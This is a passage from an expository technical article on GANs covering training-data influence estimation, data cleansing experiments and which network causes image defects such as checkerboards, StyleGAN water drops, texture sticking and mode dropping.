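The new term is the matrix J. Each entry is a second derivative of V with respect to one generator weight and one discriminator weight, and measures how fast the gradient for the generator weight changes with the discriminator weight. J is an off-diagonal block of the Jacobian, the full matrix of derivatives of both networks' gradients. At the first step, the deletion changes only Δψ. At the next step, J turns that difference into a change in θ, and from then on Jᵀ also feeds the change in θ back into the discriminator.

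J consists entirely of second derivatives. If J were zero, Δθ would stay zero and no photograph would have any influence. Terashita and colleagues point out that the faster supervised methods that skip second derivatives therefore cannot simply be transferred to GANs.

### One deletion, several answers

The two-parameter GAN has V = ψ(c − θ), where c is the data, θ the generator's output and ψ the discriminator's slope. Its J is −1, and without a penalty its other second derivatives are zero. Suppose that the data are now eleven points, ten at 0.5 and a stray one at −5. This discriminator responds only to their average, so c = 0 as before. Deleting the stray point moves c to 0.5. (The estimator above keeps dividing by the original eleven, which would move c only to 0.45. The example uses the ordinary average.)

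With η = 0.1, the two runs have the same θ after one step, but ψ differs by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After two steps, θ differs by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The approximation is exact here because the updates are linear. The table gives the later differences in θ. The second run uses the same penalty on the discriminator's slope as before (γ = 1).

| Step at which training stops | Change in θ, no penalty | Change in θ, with penalty |
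|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 31 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| 63 | −0.18 | 0.49 |
| 94 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

Without the penalty, the stray point's effect depends on when training stops. At step 31, the generator is 1.08 further left than it would have been without the point. At step 63, the same point has pushed the generator to the right, away from itself. Both results are correct for the generator at that step. With the penalty, the effect settles at 0.5, the distance the data average moved.

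Timing also matters for a single use of an image. Suppose the stray point is missing from only one discriminator step, which adds 0.05 to ψ. Without a penalty, this raises the final θ by 0.054 if the step came 16 steps before the end, and lowers it by 0.063 if it came 47 steps before the end. With the penalty, it raises θ by 0.027 in the first case and lowers it by 0.006 in the second. In a GAN that still rotates when training stops, a photograph's influence can therefore depend on its place in the last shuffled pass through the collection. Berard and colleagues found substantial rotation in every trained GAN they examined.

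### Replaying training or assuming that it has settled

In practice, the 2021 method scores the whole collection in a single backward pass, instead of following the difference forward for each photograph. It saves the weights, batches and latent vectors at every training step. It then starts from the gradient of E at the final weights and works backwards, multiplying by the transposed update matrix of each earlier step in turn. The discriminator's part of the result at each step shows how a small change to ψ at that step would have altered the final E. A photograph's score is the product of this part and the photograph's missing gradient, summed over the steps that used the photograph.

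The program computes only the Jacobian's product with one vector, so it never has to write out the full Jacobian, which has as many entries as the number of weights squared. It does require the weights saved at each step. For two networks with a total of 50 million weights, at four bytes each, that is 200 megabytes per step, so 100,000 steps would take 20 terabytes.

The 2025 paper offers an alternative that uses only the final weights. If both runs have reached equilibrium, the difference between them no longer changes from step to step. Let Δ hold the differences for both networks, Z the update matrix at the final weights and p the push from the missing photograph. Then Δ = ZΔ + p, and so

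$$\Delta = (I - Z)^{-1}p \approx p + Zp + Z^2p + \dots + Z^{M-1}p .$$

The sum avoids inverting a huge matrix. In the two-parameter GAN, the inverse gives a change in θ of 0.5 with or without the penalty, which is the right long-run answer with the penalty but a poor one without it. The first M terms of the sum instead give the exact difference after M steps. Without the penalty, 31 terms give 1.08, 63 terms give −0.18, and the sum never converges as more terms are added.

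| | Replaying training | Assuming equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about convergence | None | Training is near a stable equilibrium |
| Weights to store | One set for every step | The final set |
| Computing time grows with | The number of training steps | The number of terms, M |
| Smaller error expected after | Few training steps | Many training steps |

When the sum does not converge, Terashita and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian, which amounts to penalising large weights in both networks. In the two-parameter GAN, a multiple of 0.1 makes the sum converge to 0.495. However, this result applies to a different GAN, one with the penalty. Without the penalty, the real differences are still 1.08 and −0.18.

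The equilibrium method's proof assumes that, near the end point, each network's own loss function curves upwards in every direction. This assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since the method still works for the penalised two-parameter GAN even though the generator's loss there is a straight line in θ. The assumption looks doubtful for image GANs, because it implies a local Nash equilibrium and none of the GANs that Berard and colleagues measured had ended at one.

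Replaying requires no such assumption, but its error can grow with every step. If a single update can multiply a difference by a factor σ greater than 1, the bound on the error contains σ^(2T − 1), where T is the number of steps. With σ = 1.001 and 10,000 steps, this term is about 480 million. The bound describes the worst case, so measuring the actual error requires a comparison with real deletions.

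### Estimates against real retraining

For that comparison, Terashita and colleagues picked 100 training examples at random, retrained without each one in turn and ranked the examples by their real effect on E. They compared this ranking with the estimated one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Two rankings agree on the order of 97 per cent of pairs when tau is 0.94 and 57 per cent when it is 0.14, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

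Their simplest GAN has four parameters and learns a normal distribution from 1,000 numbers. Replaying was almost perfect at every stopping point up to 10,000 steps. The equilibrium method with M = 10,000 reached an average tau of 0.25 after 50 steps of training and 1.00 after 10,000. With M = 10, the average instead fell from 1.00 to 0.18. This is what we would expect from the two-parameter GAN, since the sum behaves like a run of about M steps.

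The other test used a DCGAN with only eight channels per layer, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Each batch had 100 digits, so one pass through the data took 100 steps. In this test E was the inception score, and the table gives averages over the eight of ten runs in which training converged.

| Training steps | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
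| Tau, replaying | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Tau, equilibrium (M = 10) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The estimates are good very early in training but poor after the generator has made a hundred passes through the data. Adding more terms did not fix the equilibrium method. Its estimates were no better than chance from step 2,000 on, although in theory it should suit long training.

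In experiments from 2021, Terashita and colleagues trained generators for 50 passes through the data, then estimated the effect of leaving out an image during the last 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 passes. They checked 200 images in each of ten repeats, using FID and the inception score for digits and the log-likelihood for points in a plane. The rankings were better than chance throughout, but they became less accurate as the image was left out of more passes. The effect of removing an image from the last pass can therefore be estimated more reliably than the effect of removing it from all of training, which is what training-data attribution requires.

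After each real deletion in these experiments, the retraining reuses the original starting weights and random draws, so it measures the image's effect along only one training path. In one 2021 run, many of the digits marked as harmful were 1s, but in a run with another random seed, many were 7s and none were 4s.

### Training without the harmful images

The change from 1s to 7s occurred because the first generator drew too many 1s and the second drew too many 7s. A perfectly clear 1 can be harmful because it leads a generator that already draws too many 1s to draw even more. Whether an image is harmful in this sense depends on both the image and the training run.

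In the first run, Terashita and colleagues removed half of the 50,000 training digits and then fed the generator the same latent vectors as before. Some vectors that had produced a 1 now produced another digit. The pictures became more varied but do not seem to have become sharper. FID fell by 0.85 in that run and changed by −0.45, +0.09, −0.71 and −0.12 in four others.

The 2025 experiments compared several ways of choosing which digits to remove. The next table shows the average change in FID over 17 runs after removing 30 per cent of 50,000 digits. Negative numbers are improvements. This FID uses features from a small digit classifier, so the figures cannot be compared with those for faces or churches.

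| How the images were chosen | Retraining from the start | Retraining the last pass only |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on FID, replaying | −0.40 | −0.37 |
| Estimated effect on FID, equilibrium | +2.48 | +0.11 |
| Estimated effect on the discriminator's loss, replaying | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| Most unusual images | +1.44 | +0.37 |
| At random | −0.20 | −0.01 |

Unexpectedly, random removal also helped when training restarted from the beginning. With half of the digits gone, it lowered FID by 0.34, nearly as much as the 0.38 from replaying. Terashita and colleagues suggest that deletion acts like a lower learning rate, because the average still divides by the original number of images, which shrinks the gradient from real images. They report that replaying still gave significantly larger gains than random removal. The last-pass figures are better evidence for replaying, because random removal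 changed almost nothing there.

Despite the argument against it, the discriminator's loss seems to carry some information about image quality, but not reliably. In the 2021 digit experiments, choosing images by their effect on that loss lowered FID by up to 0.20, about half the gain from choosing by FID itself. In the 2025 table, this method nearly matches the better one in one column and makes the result slightly worse in the other.

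Removing the most unusual images worked in the four-parameter GAN, where Terashita and colleagues had contaminated the data by drawing about 5 per cent of it from a second distribution. Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, did as well there as replaying. On digits, Isolation Forest raised FID because it discarded rare images, while the influence estimates mostly discarded common ones.

Adding up individual influences also ignores how deletions interact. If a generator draws too many 1s, removing some 1s from the training data may help even though removing all of them would not. When Terashita and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the digits, chosen by estimated effect, and retrained from scratch, FID rose by 12.69.

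### StyleGAN

The StyleGAN test in *Data Cleansing for GANs* uses a generator closer in size to the ones people use, but covers only part of its training. Terashita and colleagues took a StyleGAN already trained on human faces from FFHQ and trained it further on 3,336 pictures of cats, at 256 by 256 pixels. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices added to them. The influence estimates cover only those matrices and the cat pictures, so they can't show how any of the FFHQ portraits influenced the generator.

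The method also needed changes for modern training. StyleGAN's final generator uses a running average of its weights over many training steps, and the optimiser, RMSProp, rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients. The 2025 estimator accounts for this averaging but ignores how the deletion changes the gradient history used for rescaling.

Replaying improved FID more than any other method Terashita and colleagues compared. It also raised coverage, a measure of how much of the variety in real images the generator reproduces, from 0.696 to 0.717, while random removal lowered it to 0.691. As with the digits, many of the harmful images showed a common type, here yellow striped cats, and many of the helpful ones showed rarer coats. The experiment took so much computation that they ran it only once, so they could not measure how much these figures would vary by chance. They also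 did not compute the real effect of deleting any single cat image, so the accuracy of the individual estimates is unknown at this scale.

### Similar images and single features

*GMValuator* (2023) reduces computation by avoiding retraining. It matches generated images with similar training images and divides the credit among them, allowing for image quality. It works with any image generator, regardless of size. However, its scores measure similarity, and the photograph that most resembles a generated door need not be its source. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that methods based on similar features often perform poorly because they disregard how the generator behaves.

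Much recent work on attribution concerns diffusion models, whose training is closer to the supervised case. One network learns from a loss that contains the training images, so an image's gradient reaches the generator directly and there is no J to estimate. Researchers often test these attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) explains that this score measures how well a method predicts what happens when the training set changes. This test is stricter than visual resemblance and broadly similar to the comparison with real deletions above.

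*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) traces the subject, style and background of a generated image to training images separately, by giving different weight to different parts of the diffusion model. For a watercolour of a cartoon creature in a bamboo forest, its method retrieves different training images for each of the three.

The GAN estimator could in principle be used for a single feature too, because E can be any differentiable function of the generated images. For the church with a door halfway up its tower, E could be a segmentation network's score for "door" at that spot in the picture. The backward pass would then be used to rank every training photograph by its estimated effect on the door. Terashita and colleagues tested the estimator only on measures of whole sets of images. A score for a single picture may be harder to predict, since a small change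 in the generator can make the same latent vector produce a different digit.

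## Image defects and which network they come from

Some defects in generated images resemble nothing in the training photographs, so removing photographs one at a time is unlikely to explain them. Early GANs often covered their images with a faint grid, and most portraits from the first StyleGAN contain a blob like a drop of water. The generator produces the whole image, including these defects. But the discriminator receives millions of images during training and should have learned that photographs don't have them. Researchers have disagreed about which network to repair.

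### Fine texture as a sum of waves

Much of the dispute concerns fine texture, which researchers study by splitting an image into waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high-frequency waves describe changes from one pixel to the next. For example, the row of pixels 3, 1, 3, 1 is an average of 2 plus a wave that alternates between +1 and −1, which is the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold.

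Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, summarise an image by its power at each frequency r, averaged over all directions θ:

$$\tilde S(r) = \underset{\theta}{\text{average}}\; |\hat I(r,\theta)|^2 ,$$

where Î is the strength of one wave. The scale runs from r = 0, the overall brightness, to r = 1, a checkerboard of single pixels. In photographs, the power falls steeply as r rises, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Generated images often depart from this curve at high frequencies. A person may notice nothing, yet Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, used the curve to identify generated faces with up to 100 per cent accuracy on public benchmarks.

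### How enlarging a grid makes a checkerboard

A generator starts with a small grid of numbers and enlarges it several times. Many early generators did this by transposed convolution, in which each cell of the small grid adds a patch of values to the large one. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the checkerboard pattern in generated images to the way these patches overlap. If each patch is three pixels wide and the patches start two pixels apart, every second pixel receives two contributions and the others receive one. When every cell is 1 and the patch is (1, 1, 1), the output away from the edges is 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical effects multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others.

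The generator could learn to avoid uneven output. With a patch (a, b, c), pixels alternately receive a + c and b, so the output is even whenever b = a + c, as in (½, 1, ½). Odena and colleagues argue that meeting such conditions uses up much of the network's capacity, and that trained networks rarely meet them fully. To fix the problem, they enlarged the grid by copying each cell into its neighbours and then applied an ordinary convolution.

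The grid was present in images from generators with random weights, before any training. With the new enlargement method, it didn't appear before or after training. The new method also removed it from networks that redraw photographs in the style of a painting. Odena and colleagues took this as evidence that the grid comes from the enlargement method rather than from adversarial training. These tests show how the grid first arises, but they don't explain why the many corrections a generator receives during training left it in place.

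Durall and colleagues describe the problem in terms of frequencies. One form of transposed convolution first inserts zeros between the existing values. The row 2, 2, 2 becomes 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, which is a constant 1 plus a high-frequency wave that alternates between 1 and -1. In general, the inserted zeros add a copy of the original spectrum at high frequencies, which later filters have to remove. Filling the gaps with averages of neighbouring values instead suppresses the copy but leaves too little fine detail.

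To study this without a discriminator, Durall and colleagues shrank photographs to half their size and trained a small network to restore them, using only the error in each pixel. Transposed convolution gave far too much high-frequency power, and interpolation gave too little. When they added a penalty for errors in the spectrum, three layers of 3 by 3 filters still could not correct the spectrum, but three layers of 5 by 5 filters greatly reduced the error.

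Durall and colleagues then gave full GANs both the larger filters and the penalty, and reported that this corrected the distortion in generated faces. The penalty compares the generator's output with the average spectrum of 1,000 real photographs, so the photographs influence the generator without going through the discriminator. Because the experiment replaced the old filters and supplemented the discriminator's signal at the same time, it can't show which of the two was inadequate.

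### How a discriminator can cause the same pattern

Odena and colleagues suggested that the discriminator can also contribute to image defects. Discriminators shrink an image as they process it, often by applying a filter at every second pixel. A filter three pixels wide then covers half of the pixels in a row twice and the rest once. Training sends the gradient back along the same connections, so some pixels can receive much stronger corrections than their neighbours just because the filter covers them more often.

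Odena and colleagues tested the discriminator's effect using a generator whose design made a grid pattern neither more nor less likely. The pattern was strong when the discriminator's first layer skipped every second pixel, and very mild when that layer was an ordinary one. The generator drew the pattern, but the only reported difference between the two cases was in the discriminator.

A second explanation concerns what the discriminator can detect. According to Schwarz and colleagues, the 2021 paper that introduced the SSD-GAN system argued that shrinking the image discards high-frequency information. If so, the discriminator could not detect wrong textures or correct them.

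### Testing each network without the other

Schwarz and colleagues tested these explanations by separating the two networks. For the generator, they paired ten images with ten latent vectors and trained a small Progressive GAN generator to reproduce each image from its vector. They trained it on the error in each pixel, without a discriminator, and compared several ways of enlarging the grid.

Some of the images were 64-by-64-pixel portraits. Others were artificial patterns with equally strong peaks at about 10 and 80 per cent of the highest frequency. The patterns make it possible to tell whether a network has difficulty with high frequencies or with weak ones. Photographs alone can't show this, because their high frequencies are also weak.

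Bilinear interpolation, which fills gaps with weighted averages, had trouble with the high peak throughout training. Its reconstructions of the artificial patterns scored 21.1 decibels, compared with 38.6 for zero insertion, which means its squared error was about 56 times larger. Zero insertion reproduced both peaks well but left excess power at the checkerboard frequency.

That excess disappeared when Schwarz and colleagues added a loss on the logarithm of the spectrum. To see why the logarithm helps, suppose an image has a coarse wave of strength 100 and a fine wave of strength 1. Making the coarse wave 10 per cent too strong adds 10² = 100 to the squared error, while doubling the fine wave adds only 1. If we compare the logarithms of their power instead, the squared errors are 0.04 for the coarse wave and 1.9 for the fine one.

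So the generator can compensate for the pattern its own upsampling creates if the loss is sensitive enough to it. Its filters were mostly 3 by 3, the size that had failed for Durall and colleagues, but it had more layers than their small restoration network. It had to reproduce ten images, which is easier than generating endless new ones, although Schwarz and colleagues found the same behaviour with other numbers of images.

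To test the discriminator, Schwarz and colleagues replaced the generator with ten blocks of adjustable pixels, each with a label that matched it to one target image. The discriminator trained as usual, and its gradient moved the pixels directly. The low-frequency and high-frequency peaks in the artificial patterns developed at about the same speed, which contradicts the claim that discriminators can't detect high frequencies. The errors remained between the peaks, where the target images had little power. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that discriminators struggle with frequencies of low magnitude. In photographs, this looks like a problem with high frequencies because the high frequencies are weak.

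The gradient from every discriminator that shrank the image also left visible flaws in the adjusted pixels. On portraits, the best of these discriminators reached 25.5 decibels, while a fully connected network that didn't shrink the image reached 28.1. Such a network is impractical for large images because it needs a separate weight for every pixel.

### Changing the discriminator's signal in full GANs

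StyleGAN2's images are hard to explain by upsampling alone. The generator uses bilinear interpolation, which should leave too little fine texture, yet its images have too much power at the highest frequencies. Schwarz and colleagues continued training three StyleGAN2 generators with a second discriminator that received only the spectrum. They then measured how often a simple classifier could tell real from generated images by the spectrum. The ideal result would be 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

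| Images | Classifier accuracy, before | Classifier accuracy, after | FID, before | FID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, 256 pixels wide | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs, 512 pixels wide | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces, 1,024 pixels wide | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The second discriminator improved the spectrum most for dogs, but FID became much worse. The averaged spectrum discards the position and direction of every wave, so images that look very different can have the same averaged spectrum. The classifier was tested on only about 200 images per dataset, so the change for faces could partly be due to chance.

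The generator's design still mattered when the discriminator's signal improved. In smaller GANs trained on cats with the second discriminator, the classifier was right 77 per cent of the time when the generator inserted zeros and 62 per cent when the generator copied neighbouring cells. Schwarz and colleagues regard the artefacts as an open problem and argue that researchers should give the discriminator more of the attention they give to generators.

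### Too sensitive, or not sensitive enough

*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) reaches what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that discriminators depend too heavily on high frequencies, which makes it harder for the generator to learn the coarse content of an image.

In one experiment, the discriminator of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 scored images that combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies, or fine texture, of another. A real photograph scored lower with fine texture from a generated image than with fine texture from a different photograph. The swap between photographs is a useful control because any swap leaves edges and texture misaligned. Generated images scored higher with all their high frequencies removed than when complete, so their fine texture was evidently part of how the discriminator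 identified them as generated.

Li and colleagues then filtered out the high frequencies of all images, real and generated, before passing them to the discriminator. On celebrity faces, this lowered the FID of one GAN from 12.46 to 7.17 and that of another from 21.52 to 6.59. At one setting on CIFAR-10, filtering all images lowered FID from 20.05 to 18.74, but filtering only the generated images in the discriminator's step made it much worse, raising it to 100. Filtering only the generated images creates an artificial difference that the discriminator can use without learning anything about content.

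The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues measured how much the discriminator's score changed when they replaced or removed fine texture. Schwarz and colleagues measured how accurately the gradient corrected each frequency. A discriminator could reject almost every image because of its texture and still give the generator an inaccurate gradient for correcting that texture, since rejecting an image takes only a single score, while correcting it takes the right value at every pixel.

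SSD-GAN makes the discriminator more sensitive to frequencies by adding a classifier of the spectrum, while the filter keeps some frequencies from the main discriminator. On CIFAR-10, FID was 16.73 with SSD-GAN, 18.54 with the filter and 15.40 with both. These results fit the idea that a discriminator can rely on texture while giving the generator poor corrections to it. They would be hard to explain if discriminators were simply too sensitive to high frequencies, or not sensitive enough. But the two papers used different networks and images, so running both tests on the same discriminator would give better evidence.

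### Water drops in StyleGAN

The blobs in StyleGAN images are easier to trace. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* that most images contained a blob resembling a drop of water. Even when the blob wasn't visible in the final image, it was present in the generator's activation maps, where it appeared at a resolution of about 64 by 64 and became stronger in later layers.

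"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" traces the droplet-like blobs in StyleGAN's images to the step that standardises each activation map. This step erases the size of one map relative to another, which might carry useful information. For example, if the generator shrinks a map's values from +1 and −1 to a tenth of that size, standardising restores them to +1 and −1.

A single large spike gets around this. Suppose the map has 10,000 cells, half at +1 and half at −1, and one cell changes to 1,000. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 10, so standardising turns the ordinary values into roughly +0.1 and −0.1. The generator has weakened the rest of the map by producing one extreme value. Karras and colleagues proposed that the water drop is this spike.

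Their redesign, used in StyleGAN2, divides by an expected standard deviation instead of a measured one. If style i multiplies input map i by s_i, and w_ij is the weight from that map to output map j, the new weights are

$$w''_{ij} = \frac{s_i\,w_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i\,w_{ij})^2}} ,$$

leaving out the positions within each filter. With two inputs, weights of 3 and 4, and both styles equal to 1, the result is 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling both styles gives the same result, so the overall size still cancels out. But the formula contains no values from the activation maps, and a spike in one place can no longer weaken the rest of the map.

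The drops disappeared after retraining. FID on faces only went from 4.40 to 4.39, so the defect had barely affected the score even though it appeared in most images. Removing the standardising step altogether also eliminated the drops, but made it harder to combine styles from different portraits.

These experiments are strong evidence that the standardising step was necessary for the drops, but weaker evidence for the exact role of the spike. Rare failures offer some support for the proposed role. In perhaps one image in a thousand, the drop failed to form and the picture was badly corrupted. In the example that Karras and colleagues examined, facial features were too strong at the layer where the drop should have appeared, and several stray drops followed. But something earlier in the generator might have caused both the missing drop and the damage. Ablating the units that carry the drop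 in ordinary images would test the explanation. If it is right, ablation would spoil these pictures, even though it has repaired other defects.

*Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) also reports water drops, in a network that turns one kind of picture into another and uses the same kind of normalisation. To remove them, it proposes keeping the standardising step but limiting the scale and shift that follow. Because the drops also appeared in this different network, the normalisation layer is a more likely cause. But if limiting the scale and shift is enough to remove the drops, standardising causes them only in combination with that later step.

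### Why the discriminator did not eliminate the drops

Karras and colleagues called the drops "puzzling" because a discriminator should be able to detect such a consistent flaw. The discriminator may have been unable to detect them, or able to detect only obvious ones. Or it may have penalised them, but the generator had no easy way to improve. Shrinking the spike slightly would also make the rest of the map too strong, and the damage to the face might lower the score more than the smaller drop raised it.

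The two explanations call for different repairs. If the first is right, a better discriminator would help. If the second is right, a harsher penalty might only move the drop into hair or background, where it is harder to see, and the generator would need another way to control the strength of its maps. The redesign provided one, which makes the second explanation appealing. But the redesign would have worked under the first explanation too, because training would no longer reward the generator for producing spikes.

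An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by saving copies of the discriminator throughout training, painting drops onto real photographs and checking whether the drops lower the discriminator's scores. If they do, the discriminator can detect the defect, and the explanation must lie in how the generator responded.

### Textures that stick to the screen

Another defect is easiest to see in motion. When a generated head turned, the teeth sometimes stayed aligned with the camera before jumping to a new position. In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues suspected progressive growing, which adds higher-resolution layers to the networks during training. Each resolution serves for a while as the final output and has to supply the finest detail it can, which may leave too much high-frequency content in the middle layers. StyleGAN2 dropped progressive growing.

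But *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) found that fur and hair still stuck to fixed positions on the screen, and attributed this mainly to aliasing. If a layer produces a wave too fine for its pixel grid, it appears as a coarser wave whose form depends on where the pixels lie. Imperfect enlargement also leaves faint traces of the earlier grid. Later layers can amplify these signals into a set of screen coordinates and attach textures to them.

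The new generator, StyleGAN3, uses much stronger filters, temporarily doubles the resolution around each nonlinear step and extends its maps beyond the edges of the picture. To measure the result, Karras and colleagues shifted the generator's input and compared the new picture with a shifted copy of the old one. Agreement rose from 16.2 to 63.0 decibels, so the squared error fell by a factor of nearly 50,000. FID improved slightly, from 5.14 for the original StyleGAN2 to 4.62. Because the discriminator stayed the same, this is good evidence that the generator's design caused most of the sticking.

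*Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, cites StyleGAN3 as an example of the remedy because it avoids inputs that could encode pixel positions. StyleGAN2's random noise is one such input. Removing it early in the redesign left agreement almost unchanged, at 15.8 decibels, but adding noise back to the finished generator lowered agreement from 63.0 to 24.5 decibels. Removing one source of screen position has little effect while others remain, so testing possible causes one at a time would have made the noise look harmless. Similarly, ablating one of two redundant door units leaves the door in place.

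Teeth still didn't move correctly in StyleGAN3 faces. Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator happens to favour front teeth at certain pixel positions. This is plausible because the training portraits are aligned, but the researchers did not test it by changing the discriminator. If they are right, the discriminator is the main cause of sticking in teeth, while the generator is the main cause in fur.

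Training one version of StyleGAN3 sometimes collapsed early, because the generator was slow to produce high frequencies and the discriminator could reject its images too easily. Blurring all of the discriminator's input images early in training, then gradually reducing the blur to nothing, prevented this. The change fits the findings of Li and colleagues.

The StyleGAN3 redesign may also have introduced a defect. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) reports bands on the skin in nearly every StyleGAN3 sample examined, but not in those from StyleGAN2. The paper presents a competing generator, and its researchers judged the images by eye, so a blind comparison would be stronger evidence.

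### Heatmaps of a discriminator's judgement

A more direct approach is to ask which pixels determined the discriminator's score. *Interpreting Galaxy Deblender GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (2020) did this for a GAN that separates images of two overlapping galaxies. Astronomers need such tools because many galaxies overlap in survey images.

The method adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score and divides it among the inputs of each neuron, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. For an image classified as real, the rule is

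$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[w_{ij}x_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{kj}x_k]^+}\,R_j ,$$

where x_i is the value of input i, w_ij its weight into neuron j, R the relevance and []⁺ sets negative values to zero. The formula here leaves out a bias term. If a neuron has relevance 1 and its inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, the first receives 0.75, the second 0.25 and the third nothing. For an image classified as fake, the rule uses only the negative contributions.

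In a successful training run, the heatmaps for generated galaxies showed a ring of suspicious pixels around the bright centre. The ring became thinner as the generator improved, but the scores for the three example images barely changed (0.001, 0.001 and 0.003). The discriminator was still almost certain near the end of training that the galaxies were fake.

In real images, maps from failed runs outlined a rectangle that nobody could see in the picture. The rectangle came from a data preparation step that shifted, rotated or scaled one of the two galaxies and filled the missing pixels with zeros. The true sky is nearly black but contains faint noise, which the filled areas lacked. Comparing pixel values in two small regions confirmed this difference, and increasing the contrast made the boundary visible.

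The discriminator could therefore recognise real images by the rectangle, however convincing the generated galaxies were. The paper reports that filling the gaps with realistic noise solved the problem, but it gives no measurements from before and after. The problem came from the training images rather than from either network. The discriminator had correctly learned a feature of those images, and a generator that copied the rectangle would have met the training objective better while producing images less useful for astronomy.

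Heatmaps can also miss the pixels where training corrects the generator most, because they divide up the discriminator's score, whereas the generator learns from the score's gradient. For example, a pixel with a value of 0 and a weight of 5 contributes 0 × 5 = 0 to the score, so the heatmap shows it as dark. Its gradient is still 5, so training would strongly push the generator to brighten it.

### What each kind of test can establish

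Testing a network alone is the best way to find out what it can do. Such tests showed that upsampling doesn't have to produce a checkerboard, which inspecting a finished GAN could not have shown. But in full training each network changes in response to the other, so a result from an isolated network, such as the discriminator's trouble with weak frequencies, has to be checked again there.

Redesigning one network and retraining accounts for that interaction and shows whether a repair works. It is slow, though, and a successful repair doesn't always identify the fault. In the two-parameter GAN, for example, a penalty on either network stopped the spiral. Heatmaps need no retraining and can reveal a problem nobody had thought to test for, as with the rectangle, but researchers still have to confirm the suspicion by changing the data or the network.

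Retraining is most informative when researchers vary both networks. Karras and colleagues did this while developing StyleGAN2, though their aim was to find a good design, not to trace defects to either network. The table shows four of their nine combinations for faces. The new generator sums the images produced at each resolution, and the new discriminator has shortcut connections between layers. Path length measures how abruptly the image changes as the latent vector changes, and lower values tend to accompany better-formed objects.

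| Generator | Discriminator | FID | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4.32 | 265 |
| New | Original | 4.33 | 169 |
| Original | New | 3.58 | 269 |
| New | New | 3.31 | 125 |

Using the new discriminator alone lowered FID by 0.74, while using the new generator alone raised it by 0.01. The generator accounted for nearly all the change in path length. Most of each gain can therefore be credited to one network. But changing both networks lowered FID by 1.01, which is 0.28 more than the two separate effects combined. That extra 0.28 can't be credited to either network alone, and without repeated training runs, it is hard to say how much of it is chance.

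### When blame cannot be divided

The same calculation fails when a defect needs both a generator that produces it and a discriminator that misses it. Suppose a grid appears in 80 per cent of images. A new generator alone lowers this to 5 per cent, a new discriminator alone also lowers it to 5 per cent, and using both lowers it to 2 per cent. Each change alone removes 75 percentage points, so adding their effects gives 150, although there were only 80 to remove.

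The Shapley value would still divide the defect between the two networks. Whichever change comes first removes 75 points and the other removes 3, so each network receives an average of 39. The two redundant door units also received equal shares, but removing either one alone changed nothing, whereas changing either network alone removes almost the whole defect. The equal shares don't show this difference, which an engineer choosing a repair would most need to know.

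For such a defect, it is more useful to say which changes would prevent it and what they would make worse. Redesigning StyleGAN's generator removed the water drops without worsening FID, so it was a sensible repair even if a better discriminator could also have prevented them. The repair's success doesn't show that the discriminator had worked properly.

The church with a door halfway up its tower could be a defect of this kind. An experimenter could save discriminators from throughout training and test them on pairs of churches that differ only in the height of the door. If the discriminators scored both versions equally, training gave the generator little push to move the door. If they consistently gave the raised door a lower score, the experimenter would then look for what made it hard for the generator to draw the door elsewhere.

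## Objects that a generator leaves out

Water drops and misplaced doors are at least visible in the picture. A generator can also fail by never drawing something, such as the people who stand outside churches in some of its training photographs. Researchers call this mode dropping: the generator fails to produce some kinds of content present in the training data. (A mode is a peak of the data distribution, here a common kind of image. Many papers use "mode collapse" for the same failure, though it can also mean that every generated image looks alike.)

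It is hard to say which part of a generator caused an object to be missing, because the object leaves no pixels to trace back and dissection finds no unit for an object that the generator never draws. A single generated image of a church with nobody outside doesn't even show that a person is missing, because plenty of real churches have nobody outside. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) therefore compared generated images with real photographs, first in bulk and then one photograph at a time.

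### Counting objects in bulk

"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" first compares 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones, using a segmentation network to measure how many pixels each class of object covers. A Progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences. Three generators trained on bedrooms had different gaps.

| Compared with real bedrooms | FSD | Objects that appear too little |
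|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, some furniture |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |
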